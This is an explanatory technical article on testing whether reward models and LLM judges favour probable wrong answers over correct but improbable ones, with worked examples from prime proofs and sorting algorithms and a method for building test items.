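# Testing AI evaluators with correct but improbable answers

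## What the test asks of an evaluator

An evaluator is anything that scores or accepts the answers a language model writes. Developers want it to respond to the quality of an answer, but a learned evaluator may respond partly to how predictable the answer is. One way to check is to compare its scores for correct but improbable answers, which someone has verified but the model seldom writes, with its scores for wrong answers that the model often writes. If the wrong answers score higher, something other than correctness is affecting the scores.

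The usual response to a request to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers is Euclid's proof. It multiplies any finite list of primes together and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list lacks. Filip Saidak published a quite different proof in 2006. It starts with any whole number n greater than 1. Since n and n + 1 share no prime factor, n(n + 1) has at least two different prime factors. That product shares no prime factor with the number after it, so multiplying those two gives a number with at least three. This step can be repeated forever, and starting from n = 2 it gives 6, 42, 1806 and so on.

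A third reply is that multiplying the first few primes together and adding one always gives a prime, so there is always a bigger prime. This reads almost exactly like Euclid's argument, but it is wrong because the first six primes give 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

A sound evaluator scores both real proofs above the false argument. It need not score the real proofs equally, since one may be clearer than the other. A pair in which the false argument scores at or above Saidak's proof is an inversion. This could happen because the false argument shares most of its wording with the best-known proof of the theorem, while Saidak's shares very little.

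### Generators, evaluators and scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The generator is the language model whose answers the evaluator scores, or whose probabilities determine which answers count as rare.

The most common learned evaluator is the reward model. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard rule, named after Bradley and Terry, that turns two scores into a preference probability:

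$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives Euclid's proof 3, the false argument 2 and Saidak's proof 1. The false argument scores 1 higher than Saidak's proof, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would choose the false argument over Saidak's proof about 73% of the time. Adding 100 to every score would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct and should not be used as a confidence level.

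Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). A pair that the model already ranks the rater's way by a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and one that it ranks the other way by the same gap has a loss of 1.31. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects training only through the raters' choices. Anything else that sways the raters has its effect the same way, including a taste for familiar text (typicality bias). A trained verifier is similar, but it learns from individual answers labeled right or wrong, and its output does estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

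An LLM judge needs no special training; it is an ordinary language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. One widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for naming a winner or declaring a tie. Accuracy is only one of the six, so a judge following that prompt could favor a wrong answer because it is detailed, not because it is probable. A test of this kind should therefore use a prompt about correctness, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does. Its judge answers yes or no to whether a line of reasoning is correct, and the score is the log probability of "yes".

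Exact checkers differ from other evaluators because the generator's likelihood of writing an answer doesn't affect their verdicts. They run a program's tests, check a formal proof or compare a final answer with a known one. A tester can use their verdicts as labels for measuring the other evaluators.

### What "improbable" means in numbers

For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, the log-likelihood per token is

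$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

which is the average log probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that number. Say a generator gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their natural logs are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, the average is −1.07, and the perplexity is about 2.9. Raise the last probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the average becomes −0.34 and the perplexity 1.4. Higher log-likelihood and lower perplexity both mean more predictable text.

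One improbable token greatly raises the perplexity of a three-token answer but barely changes that of a long one, even though that token might be the brilliant step or the mistake. If 299 tokens of a 300-token proof each have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.001, the perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if all 300 have probability 0.9.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a version of this for a task in which a model must copy a string of bits. Their theorem covers a wide class of decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence correctly and confidently, then at every sufficient length it miscopies another string, even though the average perplexity of the correct bits stays about as low as the model's confidence on the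 first string would suggest. They tested this by comparing a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. The two perplexities converged as the strings grew longer, cleanly in a small model trained for the task and with more noise in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A low average perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator has the decisive token right.

### Two cells that benchmarks fill and one that they mostly miss

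Crossing correctness with likelihood gives four kinds of answer.

| | Probable under the generator | Improbable under the generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Euclid's proof | Saidak's proof |
| **Wrong** | "The product plus one is always prime" | A garbled or irrelevant argument |

An evaluator that measured only likelihood would correctly rank Euclid's proof above the garbled argument, but it would also rank the false argument above Saidak's proof. Only comparisons like the second, where the correct answer is the less likely one, show whether an evaluator measures correctness or likelihood. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such comparisons.

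In *RewardBench* (2024), each prompt comes with a verifiably better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is counted correct if it scores the better one higher. The problem is that the answers in such benchmarks come mostly from language models. JudgeBench, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it, consists of 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For its chat questions, *RM-Bench* (2024) takes a correct answer from GPT-4o and creates the wrong one by getting a model to insert factual errors into the same text. Both answers are ordinary model prose. If either is less predictable, it is presumably the one with the inserted error, so an evaluator that favored the more likely answer would get the pair right.

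The filtering may have the same bias. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts with answers from 20 models and some written by people. They kept a factuality label only where two language models agreed on it, which could exclude a true answer if one model mislabeled it because it was unusual. For math, they used majority voting to find candidate sets of one correct and three incorrect answers, then checked every item by hand. The hand check can catch wrong labels, but it can't restore a problem that the voting excluded because too few samples reached the right answer.

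An evaluator could look accurate by always choosing the most common answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was still among the 16 in 43% of cases (95% interval: 32% to 56%). These outvoted correct answers, which belong in the top-right cell, make up about 9% of all cases, so an evaluator could fail on every one of them and still score well.

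A smaller experiment splits the result by cell. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, drew 32 samples per problem from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong sample. Besides taking the commonest answer, Korman tried a trained verifier that scores a response by how probable its reasoning is once the answer is given. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

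| How the answer was selected | All 472 problems | Correct samples in the majority (331) | Correct samples in the minority (141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 75.4% | 99.7% | 19.3% |
| Korman's verifier | 76.5% | 92.7% | 38.3% |
| Random choice | 63.8% | 84.8% | 21.7% |

Overall, the vote and the verifier are tied within the noise. On problems where correct samples are scarce, the verifier is right twice as often as the vote, which does slightly worse than picking at random. A benchmark that reported only the overall result would hide this difference. The model is very small, though, and the gap may not be the same size in larger ones. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number using arithmetic on four given numbers, the vote scored 38.8% in the minority group, probably because the wrong answers vary, so a correct answer can be the most common without being the majority.

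The 102 "Ties" prompts in RewardBench 2 come closer to what the test needs. Each prompt, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, has many equally good answers. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between right and wrong must be larger than the spread among the right answers. For example, it must score "indigo" above every color that isn't in the rainbow, even if people say "red" much more often. The scoring doesn't account for how probable each answer is, so a failure could have causes other than likelihood.

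### Unusual wording and unusual content

An answer can be improbable because it puts a common solution in uncommon words, as with Euclid's proof in contorted syntax, or because the solution or fact itself is uncommon, as with Saidak's proof in plain textbook English.

The wording problem has been familiar since *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different names for one thing compete for probability. Suppose the right answer to a question is a computer, and a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and the wrong answer "typewriter" 0.35. The wrong answer has the highest probability of the three, although the two names for the right one total 0.55. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect by taking the total probability of all the wordings of each answer choice,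 subtracting the probability of the wording offered, and summing the differences over the choices. If "computer" is the wording offered, the difference for that choice is 0.25.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) extended the concern to LLM judges in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. They define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to overrate high-likelihood sentences and underrate low-likelihood ones, compared with human ratings. In their illustration, a correct but low-likelihood sentence gets 3 out of 5 and a high-likelihood one gets 5, although the only criterion is whether the sentence covers the data. Changing the word order alone can change a sentence's likelihood without changing its meaning.

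Wording can affect an evaluator's score for reasons other than likelihood. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a reward model's scores for several replies to "What is the capital of Italy?" Plain "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome" is also an ordinary sentence, but its opening words lowered the score until the city's name appeared. The model seems to reward brevity, which is a reason to hold length and directness fixed when rewording an answer.

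Likelihood per token can be the wrong measure for unusual content. Once a generator has written the first line of Saidak's proof, the rest follows in predictable steps, so the average may look ordinary. The rare part is the decision to start that way, which is reflected in how often the proof appears among many samples. Korman's figures show that these two notions of "probable" can differ. On GSM8K, choosing the response with the highest log probability was right 63.1% of the time, no better than chance, while choosing the most common final answer was right 75.4% of the time. On Countdown, the two methods scored about the same, at 75.7% and 75.3%. A study that calls its answers improbable therefore has to specify which notion it means, as well as how it measured the evaluator's response.

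A low score is also harder to interpret for Saidak's proof than for a reworded answer. If a rewording keeps an answer's meaning and clarity, the grade for correctness should not change. With Saidak's proof, the evaluator might be penalizing an improbable answer, or it might be unable to follow the argument.

### Where an inversion does damage

Developers use reward models and judges mostly where they have no exact checker. An inversion is hard to notice there, because the winning answer reads well and nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the metrics people use to evaluate finished systems do essentially the same job and are both prone to spurious correlations. If both favor likely answers, the metric will not reveal the reward model's mistake.

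The simplest way to use a score is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. An evaluator improves on a majority vote only when it picks a correct answer that the vote passed over, and Ma and Zhang's 43% is roughly the room for that improvement. A score that tracks how common an answer is favors the same answers as the vote, so it can't provide that improvement.

Training can compound the error. As Lambert outlines it, reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable when it scores above the generator's average and less probable when it scores below. If a rare correct proof scores below a common wrong one, each round of training can make the correct proof rarer. Eventually it may stop appearing in the samples, and then even a perfect evaluator could not select it.

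## How a generator's likelihood gets into a learned score

The rule for training a reward model has no term for how probable an answer is. If the model's scores depend on that probability anyway, the dependence could come from the raters' choices, from the language model the developers started with, or, in one kind of reward model, from the formula for the score.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

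People tend to like things more once they have met them before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare answers for AI developers have the same taste, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward that such raters teach as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

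where x is the prompt and y the answer. The term r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref is the probability that a base model gives it. (A base model has only learned to predict text, with no training on people's preferences.) The noise ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete. The weight α measures the bias. If it is zero, familiarity earns nothing.

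If α is positive, a wrong answer outscores a correct one whenever α times its advantage in log probability exceeds the correct answer's advantage in quality. For example, if α is 0.5 and the wrong answer is nine times as probable, the correct answer scores higher only if its advantage in quality exceeds 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then fitted the Bradley-Terry rule to see whether the answer with the higher log-likelihood per token also got the higher helpfulness rating. They got an α of 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using likelihoods from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation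 more predictable than its rival gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time instead of 50%. A second regression on all 28,283 pairs, controlling for the difference in correctness, gave lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

These estimates are good evidence that raters favor predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they do so for no good reason. Helpfulness includes clarity and organization as well as correctness, and a clear, well-organized answer is probably also more predictable to a base model. A rater who prefers that answer isn't making a mistake. The correctness ratings are also people's opinions, so some pairs with equal ratings may contain one right answer and one wrong one. Using answers verified as correct would prevent these mismatched pairs, but raters could still prefer the more predictable answer because it is clearer.

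The same team also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and measured likelihood with five smaller models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to HelpSteer, but it is weak evidence of bias, because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and better answers may be more probable. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

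### What a biased score does to the generator

Developers usually train a generator to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

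over all distributions π whose probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, take the derivative with respect to each π(y), and set it to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging shows that log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Now put in the biased reward. The typicality term contributes exp(α log π_ref(y) / β), which is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

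$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.729 and 0.001, which rescale to about 99.9% for the common answer and about 0.1% for the rare one. With no bias, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%.

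The effect is more serious if the common answer is wrong. If the rare, correct answer is better by 1 in quality, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, an unbiased reward would raise its probability from 10% to about 86%. The biased reward lowers it to about 7%, because the common answer's likelihood bonus of 1.1 slightly exceeds the difference in quality.

These values of α are invented, and the HelpSteer estimates can't be substituted for them, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer while the regression used the average per token. If two 200-token answers have averages that differ by 0.1, the regression's α of 0.57 implies a reward gap of 0.057, and raters would pick the more predictable answer 51% of the time. The log probabilities of the whole answers differ by 20, and multiplying that by 0.57 would make raters almost certain to pick the more predictable one. For answers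 of equal length T, the exponent that agrees with the regression is 1 + α/(βT). With β at 0.1 and 200 tokens, it is about 1.03, which is far below 3 but still multiplies the more predictable answer's odds by about 1.8 in this example. The exponent would be much larger for a one-word answer, if α were the same for answers that short.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers after preference training. In their example, a direct request to name a US state produced California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers with a probability for each. Prompted this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the states probabilities close to their frequencies in a large body of pretraining text. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. Preference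 training had therefore made the rarer answers hard to get with a direct request but hadn't erased them.

Mode collapse alone is poor evidence of a biased reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. Collapse can happen even when the reward has no likelihood term and only distinguishes valid output from invalid. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for very simple models that predict each token from the previous token alone. Across eight random starting models, the share of valid output approached 100% while the variety of outputs fell toward zero. To find out whether an evaluator favors probable answers, a tester has to look at its scores, because the generator might have collapsed even with an unbiased reward.

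### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Likelihood might affect a reward model's score even if the raters were unbiased, because the language model inside the reward model formed its internal representations by learning to predict the next token. The scoring layer computes the score from those representations, and preference training may leave much of their content unchanged.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, after scoring every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that most of the models scored common English words higher. One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "love", while one from the same developer built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom"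 higher.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated where such differences come from. They used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher, and the relationship words lower, than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

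They then ranked 82 of the nouns by the log probability that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer, and found the same split. It appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the two families already differed in this way before anyone trained a reward model on them.

The ten reward models also differed in their training data and methods, which could have produced some of the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap was smaller when there were more pairs, and it took about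 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

Even after 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its preferences.

Because the experiment held the data fixed, it is strong evidence that the base model affects the scores. But it tested values rather than correctness. "Freedom" is no more correct than "love" as the greatest thing ever, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model would score a probable false proof above an improbable true one. Preference data may correct mathematical mistakes much faster than it changes a model's leaning on a question with no right answer.

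It also isn't clear that likelihood itself carries over. Llama may associate "freedom" with good things, and that association could raise both the word's probability and its reward without either causing the other. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison and found only weak correlations, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, between an answer's reward and its likelihood under one language model relative to others.

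### A reward made from two probabilities

In some reward models, likelihood is part of the definition. The formula for the best policy also works backward: if π is the policy that results from training on some reward, then that reward must have been

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Any language model and the reference it started from therefore define a score for every answer, without a scoring layer. This is an implicit reward model. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, uses this formula to train a generator on preference pairs directly.

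An implicit reward model's score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, so the model does not necessarily give higher scores to more probable answers. Suppose training lowers the probability of a common wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises that of a rare correct one from 0.001 to 0.004. The wrong answer is still more than 37 times as probable, but its log ratio is ln 0.5, or −0.69, while the correct answer's is ln 4, or 1.39, so the correct answer scores higher.

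*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is twice β, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly could learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one while that chance stayed below one in a hundred million.

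They also checked this in practice with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A one-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, when used as an implicit reward model, picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs. This was slightly better than the 98.0% of an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. When used as a generator, the implicit reward model produced no valid routes. At least on this task, the model could recognize correct answers that it couldn't write.

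Implicit reward models do have a weakness, which is their dependence on exact wording. For an ordinary reward model whose internal representations stay fixed, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the score of some other answer ȳ:

$$\Delta r(\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

Here h is the model's representation of a prompt and answer, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The score of ȳ rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. Representations capture much of the meaning of a text, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer will usually rise too.

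The corresponding expression for an implicit reward model also depends on which tokens the answers share. Where the answers use different but interchangeable tokens, the effect can change sign because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Making one wording more probable can take probability from its synonyms, so training can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

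In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four handwritten replies of each type. Both kinds of model ranked those replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit models to score disagreement higher once the wording changed.

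Realistic data gave less extreme results. These are average accuracies for six language models with one to eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test answers | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
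| | Math from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on math, the implicit reward models did no better than guessing on another set of math problems, while the ordinary ones made almost no mistakes. But among models trained on chat, the implicit ones were better at judging math and code, so they aren't worse at everything unfamiliar. The ordinary models also lost almost nine points on the paraphrased and translated chat. Razin and colleagues tried removing the reference model from the formula, which leaves the raw log probability as the score, but this didn't explain the gap between the two kinds of model.

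A learned score can be sensitive to specific tokens without favoring probable text. A paraphrase can be as probable as the original and still score badly because the evaluator wasn't trained on its words.

### What the test should show in each case

If raters' taste for familiar answers causes the effect, scores should rise with likelihood among equally correct answers. Wrong answers should outscore correct ones mainly where the correct answer is only slightly better or the wrong one is far more probable. Changing the base model shouldn't matter much, because reward models trained on the same pairs would learn to favor the same answers. A verifier trained on labels from an exact checker should show less of the effect, since those labels don't depend on raters' taste.

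If the effect is instead inherited from the base model, two reward models trained on the same pairs but built on Llama and Gemma should underrate different answers, because each would underrate those to which its own base model assigns low probability. More preference data should shrink the difference between them, though perhaps not to zero. To detect this effect, testers need to measure an answer's likelihood under the evaluator's base model as well as under the generator, because the two can differ.

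With an implicit reward model, low probability alone shouldn't lower a correct answer's score. Rewording the answer might lower it a lot, even when the new wording is no less probable. These causes can also act together, because an implicit reward model learns from the same raters as any other and can pick up their typicality bias through the ratio. A tester therefore can't identify the source of an inversion from a single reward model, and would have to vary the base model and the preference data separately to find it.

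None of this applies to an exact checker, because it isn't trained on raters' judgments, isn't built from a base model, and doesn't calculate probabilities. It may still reject a correct answer in a format that its author didn't expect. Two correct answers that pass earn equal rewards, so in the formula for the best policy, an answer that starts out nine times as likely as the other remains nine times as likely.

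## Building correct answers that the generator rarely gives

Exact checkers can supply the labels for the test. Finding suitable answers is harder, because they must be correct and rare without also being longer, messier or oddly formatted. An evaluator might mark them down for any of those traits. Building them takes six steps.

1. Choose a kind of problem where something other than an evaluator's opinion settles whether an answer is correct. This could be a program's tests, a formal proof check, a known number or a document.
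2. Collect candidate answers that might be both correct and unusual.
3. Verify each candidate and discard any that fail.
4. Measure how likely the generator is to write each remaining answer, using its log-likelihood per token and a count of how often the same approach appears in a large set of samples.
5. Pair each rare correct answer with a more probable wrong answer to the same problem, and verify that it really is wrong.
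6. Match the two answers on length, format and completeness.

Problems that ask for an object with certain properties suit the first step well, because a program can test the object directly instead of comparing it to a reference answer. If the task is to seat guests so that no two rivals sit together, for example, a program can check any seating plan, however strange. *ComBench* (2026) contains olympiad combinatorics problems of this kind, along with programs that test whether a proposed object meets the conditions. A language model helps audit whether each program still checks the claim in the original problem.

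The generator's own most common mistake is the natural choice for the fluent wrong answer. Inserting an error into a correct answer, as *RM-Bench* does, could make the wrong answer less predictable than the correct one.

Likelihoods are easiest to compare within a single problem. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) sampled 32 proofs of each theorem from a language model, used the proof checker Lean to find the correct ones, and ranked the proofs by the probability the model gave them. They used ranks because the raw probabilities varied so much from theorem to theorem. However, they ranked by the probability of the whole proof, which falls with every added token, so the lowest-ranked proofs will tend to be long. Ranking by log-likelihood per token mostly avoids this problem.

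### One item from start to finish

Suppose the task is to sort a list of n numbers into increasing order without using a built-in sorting function. Here are three answers:

```
Usual                   Unusual                 Buggy
for i = 1 to n          for i = 1 to n          for i = 1 to n
  for j = i+1 to n        for j = 1 to n          for j = i+1 to n-1
    if A[i] > A[j]          if A[i] < A[j]          if A[i] > A[j]
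      swap A[i], A[j]         swap A[i], A[j]         swap A[i], A[j]
```

The usual answer, exchange sort, compares each number with every later one and swaps them if the earlier one is larger. The unusual answer comes from *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?* (Fung, 2021). For each position i, it compares the number there with the number at every other position and swaps them if the number at i is smaller. Fung expected readers to think the loops and the inequality were wrong.

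The algorithm still sorts correctly. Given 1 2 3, the first round moves the largest number to the front, giving 3 1 2. The second round puts the first two numbers in order, giving 1 3 2, and the third gives 1 2 3. Fung proved by induction that after round i, the first i numbers are in order and the number at position i is the largest in the list. In the next round, swaps put the number at position i + 1 into its place among the earlier ones and move each larger number along by one. The largest number ends up at position i + 1, so no number after it can cause another swap. A list of n numbers is therefore in order after n rounds.

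The buggy answer is an exchange sort whose inner loop stops one place early. The last number never moves, so the output is right only if that number is the largest.

*AutoCode* (2025) describes three ways to create test inputs for programming contests: try every small input, generate large random and extreme inputs, and design inputs that defeat common wrong solutions. For this task, the small inputs alone expose the bug. There are 153 ways to order lists of one to five different numbers.

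| Input | Usual | Unusual | Buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 2 1 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 3 2 |
| All 153 orderings | 153 correct | 153 correct | 34 correct |

A tester who tried only the first two lists would have labeled the buggy program correct. The tests should also include lists with repeated numbers and long random lists. Fung's proof covers lists of every length, which no set of tests can do.

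The next step is to check whether the unusual program is improbable. It may not be, because Fung published it in 2021 and a language model could have seen it many times in training. If 2 of 10,000 sampled programs use it, and its log-likelihood per token is lower than the buggy program's, it counts as improbable on both measures.

The three programs already have the same layout and almost the same length. Their names and comments should match as well, so Fung's name for the algorithm, ICan'tBelieveItCanSort, would have to be removed. The task also shouldn't mention speed. The unusual program always makes n² comparisons, about twice as many as exchange sort, so an evaluator asked about efficiency could fairly score it lower than the usual one.

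The usual program is a control. If an evaluator can't rank it above the buggy program, the evaluator has probably missed the bug, and a low score for the unusual program would be only weak evidence that likelihood affected the score.

Changing the "<" in Fung's program to ">" gives an even closer incorrect match, which sorts into decreasing order instead of increasing order. (Fung found the algorithm this way, while making up deliberately wrong sorting algorithms.) The correct and incorrect programs then differ by one character, and the incorrect one has the comparison that most readers would expect. However, the difference in likelihood now comes mostly from a single token, so it will hardly show in the average.

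Sorting is too easy for a serious test because current models will rarely make this mistake and current evaluators will probably catch it. Test items should come from problems that the generator often gets wrong in the same way.

### Where candidates come from

The main sources of candidates differ in whether they change the wording of an answer or its content.

| Source | What becomes unusual | What settles correctness | What else may change |
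|---|---|---|---|
| Rare correct samples | Wording, content or both | An exact checker | Length, slips, digressions |
| Rewordings | Wording | The original label, if the meaning survives | Clarity |
| Code changes that preserve behavior | Wording | The original tests | Readability |
| A different proof or algorithm | Content | Tests or a formal proof check | The writer's style, efficiency |
| Little-known facts | Content | A document | How clear the question is |

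Rare correct samples are useful because the generator actually wrote them, so they are the answers that a biased evaluator would reject in practice. Finding them can take many samples. If the generator answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, 1,000 samples will include a correct answer about 63% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. The reason an answer is rare also matters, because on a hard problem even the standard solution may appear only once in a thousand samples, and its text can still be quite predictable token by token.

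Rewording an answer takes less work, but it can change the meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the prompts and answers of an existing benchmark for reward models. Some follow a fixed template and can't alter what an answer means, such as putting spaces around punctuation, but others can, such as translating it into Spanish and back five times. For some of the riskier changes, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old and new text, but they acknowledged that the meaning might not be perfectly preserved. A long proof that loses one "not" would probably still pass. A tester therefore needs to verify a reworded answer again instead of copying the old label.

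Correct but improbable answers are easy to build with code because the tester can change a correct program and rerun the tests to check that it still works. One of Wu and colleagues' changes shortens the variable names and removes unnecessary spaces, which makes the program harder to read without changing its behavior. They changed the better and worse answers alike, so that any loss of style would affect both. A tester looking for inversions needs to keep the wrong answer fluent, so it makes sense to run one version with only the correct program changed and another with both changed. Wu and colleagues also added the comment "# bad" to each line of correct programs. This doesn't affect what the programs do, but it isn't useful here because a low score would probably reflect the comment more than the program's likelihood.

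A different proof or algorithm is the clearest case of unusual content. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) collected 83 programming contest problems for *Idea First, Code Later*, each with an expert's explanation of the solution and the full official tests. They had language models write their own explanations, and an expert competitor reviewed 22 of them. Some of the correct explanations used a different technique from the official solution, and at least one that used the same technique was wrong, so comparing an answer with the official solution can't replace testing it.

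Of the 15 explanations that the expert called correct, three led to programs that failed, two because they were too slow and one because it crashed. The tester therefore has to verify the answer that the evaluator will see, not just the idea behind it. Hadhoud and colleagues also tried using a language model to label the explanations, and it agreed with the expert about correctness on 18 of the 22. The model may be useful for finding candidates, but it is too unreliable to supply the labels.

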